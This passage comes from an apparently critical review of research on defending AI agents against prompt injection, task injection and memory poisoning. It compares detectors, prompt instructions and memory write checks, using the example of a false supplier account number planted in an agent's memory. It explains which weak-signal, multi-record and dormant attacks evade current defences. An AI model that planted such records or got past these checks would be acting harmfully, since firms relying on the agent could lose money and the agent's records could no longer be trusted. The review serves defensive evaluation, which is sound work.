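| Task injection | 54.1 | 47.1 | 11.9 |
| Memory poisoning | 50.6 | 32.0 | 38.3 |

The conclusion is too broad for these results. Objective drifting and task injection both unfold over several steps, yet the DeBERTa detector stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On Qwen-3, it cut the success rate of task injection from 93.1% to 6.9%, but that of memory poisoning only from 48.0% to 41.2%.

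Repeating the user's request, by contrast, did little against task injection but cut the rate of memory poisoning on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 38.8% to 8.1%. On GPT-4o, the detector worked better against memory poisoning, halving the rate from 63.3% to 31.6%, while repeating the request lowered it only to 56.8%. Whether a defence also works across sessions therefore depends on the attack and, to some extent, on the model.

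The detector's weakness on memory poisoning makes sense, since it looks for malicious instructions and the planted text is mostly false statements about the user's preferences or habits. The detector also faced memory attacks that Jiang and colleagues had used a judge to select for looking inconspicuous.

For memory poisoning, the success rates with and without the repeated request probably come from different sets of cases. All six rates with the repeated request fit a sample of 37 cases, but the rates without a defence don't. Claude's drop is too large to be chance in samples of this size, though an easier set of cases could explain part of it. Qwen-3's drop from 48.0% to 32.4% could be chance.

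One of the paper's own examples is also weaker than it looks. The repeated request lowered the success rate of task injection by 11 percentage points for Gemini, from 43.1% to 31.9%, and by 19 points for Llama, from 86.8% to 68.1%. Yet Jiang and colleagues call it effective for Gemini and much less effective for other agents.

The researchers tested the defences against longer attacks but ran the one-shot attack only without a defence, so their results don't show that defences lose their effect against longer attacks. Near-perfect scores on AgentDojo don't provide the missing comparison, because those tests used different defences and often weak attacks.

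AgentLAB also does not report how the defences it tests affect ordinary tasks. This omission matters most for the detector, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that an injection detector with an excellent security score stopped their agent from completing most of its ordinary tasks.

### An instruction about which text to trust

Adding one paragraph to an agent's prompt can work well against some attacks and do nothing against others. Jain and colleagues tested a paragraph that tells the agent to rely on the original task context when a later addendum or certificate contradicts it. They used six scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker and three defending models. The attacker won 110 of 270 battles (40.7%) without the paragraph and 70 of 270 (25.9%) with it.

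| Defender's job | Attacker's wins without the paragraph, of 45 | With the paragraph, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to accept a conference paper | 13 | 0 |
| Sell items in a game shop | 10 | 0 |
| Assess a vendor's security | 6 | 1 |
| List actions from a meeting transcript | 30 | 23 |
| Review code | 33 | 28 |
| Help with code without revealing a password | 18 | 18 |

The paragraph eliminated the attacks that relied on forged authority, such as a false update to a reviewer's score. It made no difference to the password scenario, where the danger doesn't come from two parts of the input contradicting each other. The changes in the other three scenarios were small enough to be due to chance.

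Most of the benefit went to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost 58 of its 90 battles without the paragraph and 27 with it. GPT-5.4's losses fell only from 28 to 24, and Opus's from 24 to 19. Gemini was the only model the forged authority had deceived in this experiment, so the paragraph had less room to help the other two.

Advice to trust the earlier text suits an attack that arrives last, such as a forged update. But in a stored attack, the attacker's text may come first. By Thursday, the false account number is in the firm's records, so a correction from the real Hallam would look like the later addition. The rules Li and colleagues tested favour the current request over saved notes, which is closer to what the firm would need. Jain and colleagues used agents that started afresh in every round, so their result doesn't show how the paragraph would work in an agent with memory.

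In a small check on ordinary requests, a language model rated 22 of 30 responses as helpful without the paragraph and 23 of 30 with it. This rules out a collapse in usefulness but could easily miss a moderate drop.

Their public competition gives more evidence on the trade-off, again for agents without memory. The organisers' baseline harness lost 29.6% of its battles and passed 97.1% of ordinary tasks at the first attempt. One team's harness lost only 8.5% and passed 97.8%, so a large gain in security needn't make an agent less useful. Another harness was almost as secure, losing 8.8% of its battles, but passed only 87.4% of the tasks. These comparisons are rough because the ordinary tasks came from the development stage, when teams may have been using earlier versions of their harnesses.

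### Can injection detectors recognise text meant for memory?

Dash and colleagues tested four existing defences on attacks from MPBench. PIGuard is a trained injection detector, DataFilter and CommandSans remove suspicious text, and PromptArmor asks a large language model to find injections. The researchers also retrained or adapted three of the defences for attacks on memory.

They divide the attacks by visibility. A strong-signal attack contains a recognisable pattern, such as a command to remember something. A weak-signal attack looks like a legitimate fact, a record of past work or a normal procedure, and the agent saves it because it seems useful. The false account number on Hallam's page would be a weak-signal attack.

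| Defence | Strong-signal attacks detected (%) | Weak-signal attacks detected (%) | Harmless text flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7 | 18.3 | 0.3 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.3 | 46.7 | 5.3 |
| DataFilter | 28.9 | 10.7 | 53.3 |
| CommandSans | 68.3 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.8 | 43.3 | 8.7 |
| PromptArmor | 84.4 | 42.5 | 1.0 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.5 | 42.3 | 2.7 |

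PromptArmor had the best overall balance without adaptation, but it missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than it flagged attacks, so its warnings were misleading here.

False alarms add up because most of what an agent reads is harmless. Among 1,000 harmless documents, PromptArmor would flag about 10 and the original CommandSans about 450. If an agent discarded everything flagged, PromptArmor would barely affect its work, but CommandSans would leave it unable to do much.

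Dash and colleagues say that retraining brought no meaningful improvement and that the weakness is structural. Their overall detection rates support this better than their detailed results do. Retraining more than doubled PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks but also caused more false alarms. It reduced CommandSans's false alarms from 45.0% to 8.7% and raised its detection rate for both kinds of attack. Some of the original failure therefore came from a lack of suitable training. Still, none of the retrained detectors caught even half of the weak-signal attacks.

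The detection rates don't measure how much harm the defences would prevent, because many undetected attacks would fail later anyway when the agent didn't save them or didn't act on them. To measure that, the researchers would have to run OpenClaw and HERMES with each defence in place and count the attacks that still affected a later session.

They recommend moving the defence to the point where the agent writes to memory. The harness could limit what the agent may save, record where each entry came from and treat entries from outside sources with more caution. It could also recheck stored entries before the agent uses them. They cite OpenClaw's lower write rate as evidence for tighter limits on saving, but that rate may have other causes. They didn't test the other measures.

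### What a check on writes can and can't find

Gao and colleagues tested a consistency check on each new record before it enters memory. They also tested a combination of defences that validates writes to memory, filters out anomalies and changes how much weight retrieved records get. They found that basic write checks substantially reduced attacks contained in a single harmful record, but were much less reliable against attacks that are spread over several records or stay dormant until a particular situation arises.

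To explain the difference, they repeat a request with some of the retrieved records removed and measure how much the agent's response changes. Let $r$ be the response with all the records and $r_{-i}$ the response without record $i$. The influence of that record is

$$\Delta_i = d(r, r_{-i})$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two responses. Suppose $d$ is 1 if the payment goes to a different account and 0 if it doesn't. If a single false record sends the firm's money to the attacker, removing it restores the correct payment, so its influence is 1.

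For two records, they calculate an interaction:

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - d(r, r_{-ij})$$

Here $r_{-ij}$ is the response without either record. Suppose one record says that Hallam has a second account and another gives its number, and the attack needs both. Removing either record alone restores the correct payment, and so does removing both, so the interaction is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If the second record were irrelevant, removing it alone would change nothing, and the interaction would be $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. A positive value means that the harm depends on the records in combination.

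A dormant record has little influence on an ordinary request but a large influence when its trigger appears. Gao and colleagues measure this gap by subtracting the record's influence in the ordinary case from its influence in the triggered case. For example, if the record changes the payment only during the year-end accounts, the difference is 1.

A write check runs before the agent produces any of these responses. It can reject a record that is plainly harmful on its own, but it can't account for which records the agent will later retrieve together, or for what request. This limits any check that evaluates one record at a time, even if it uses a very good model.

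Giving a detector more history isn't enough by itself. In a small test with one family of models, *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) found that a detector with the full log of all sessions still missed many more attacks when the evidence was visible only across sessions.

Gao and colleagues argue that a filter must either admit records that look plausible or reject useful information along with the attacks. If the firm's agent used a stricter write check and refused every change to a supplier's bank details, it would keep out the false number but also keep paying Hallam's old account after a genuine change of bank. The agent could instead hold the new number until someone at the firm has phoned Hallam to confirm it. That would interrupt the user each time a supplier changed banks, which for a small firm is probably rare enough to be worth it.
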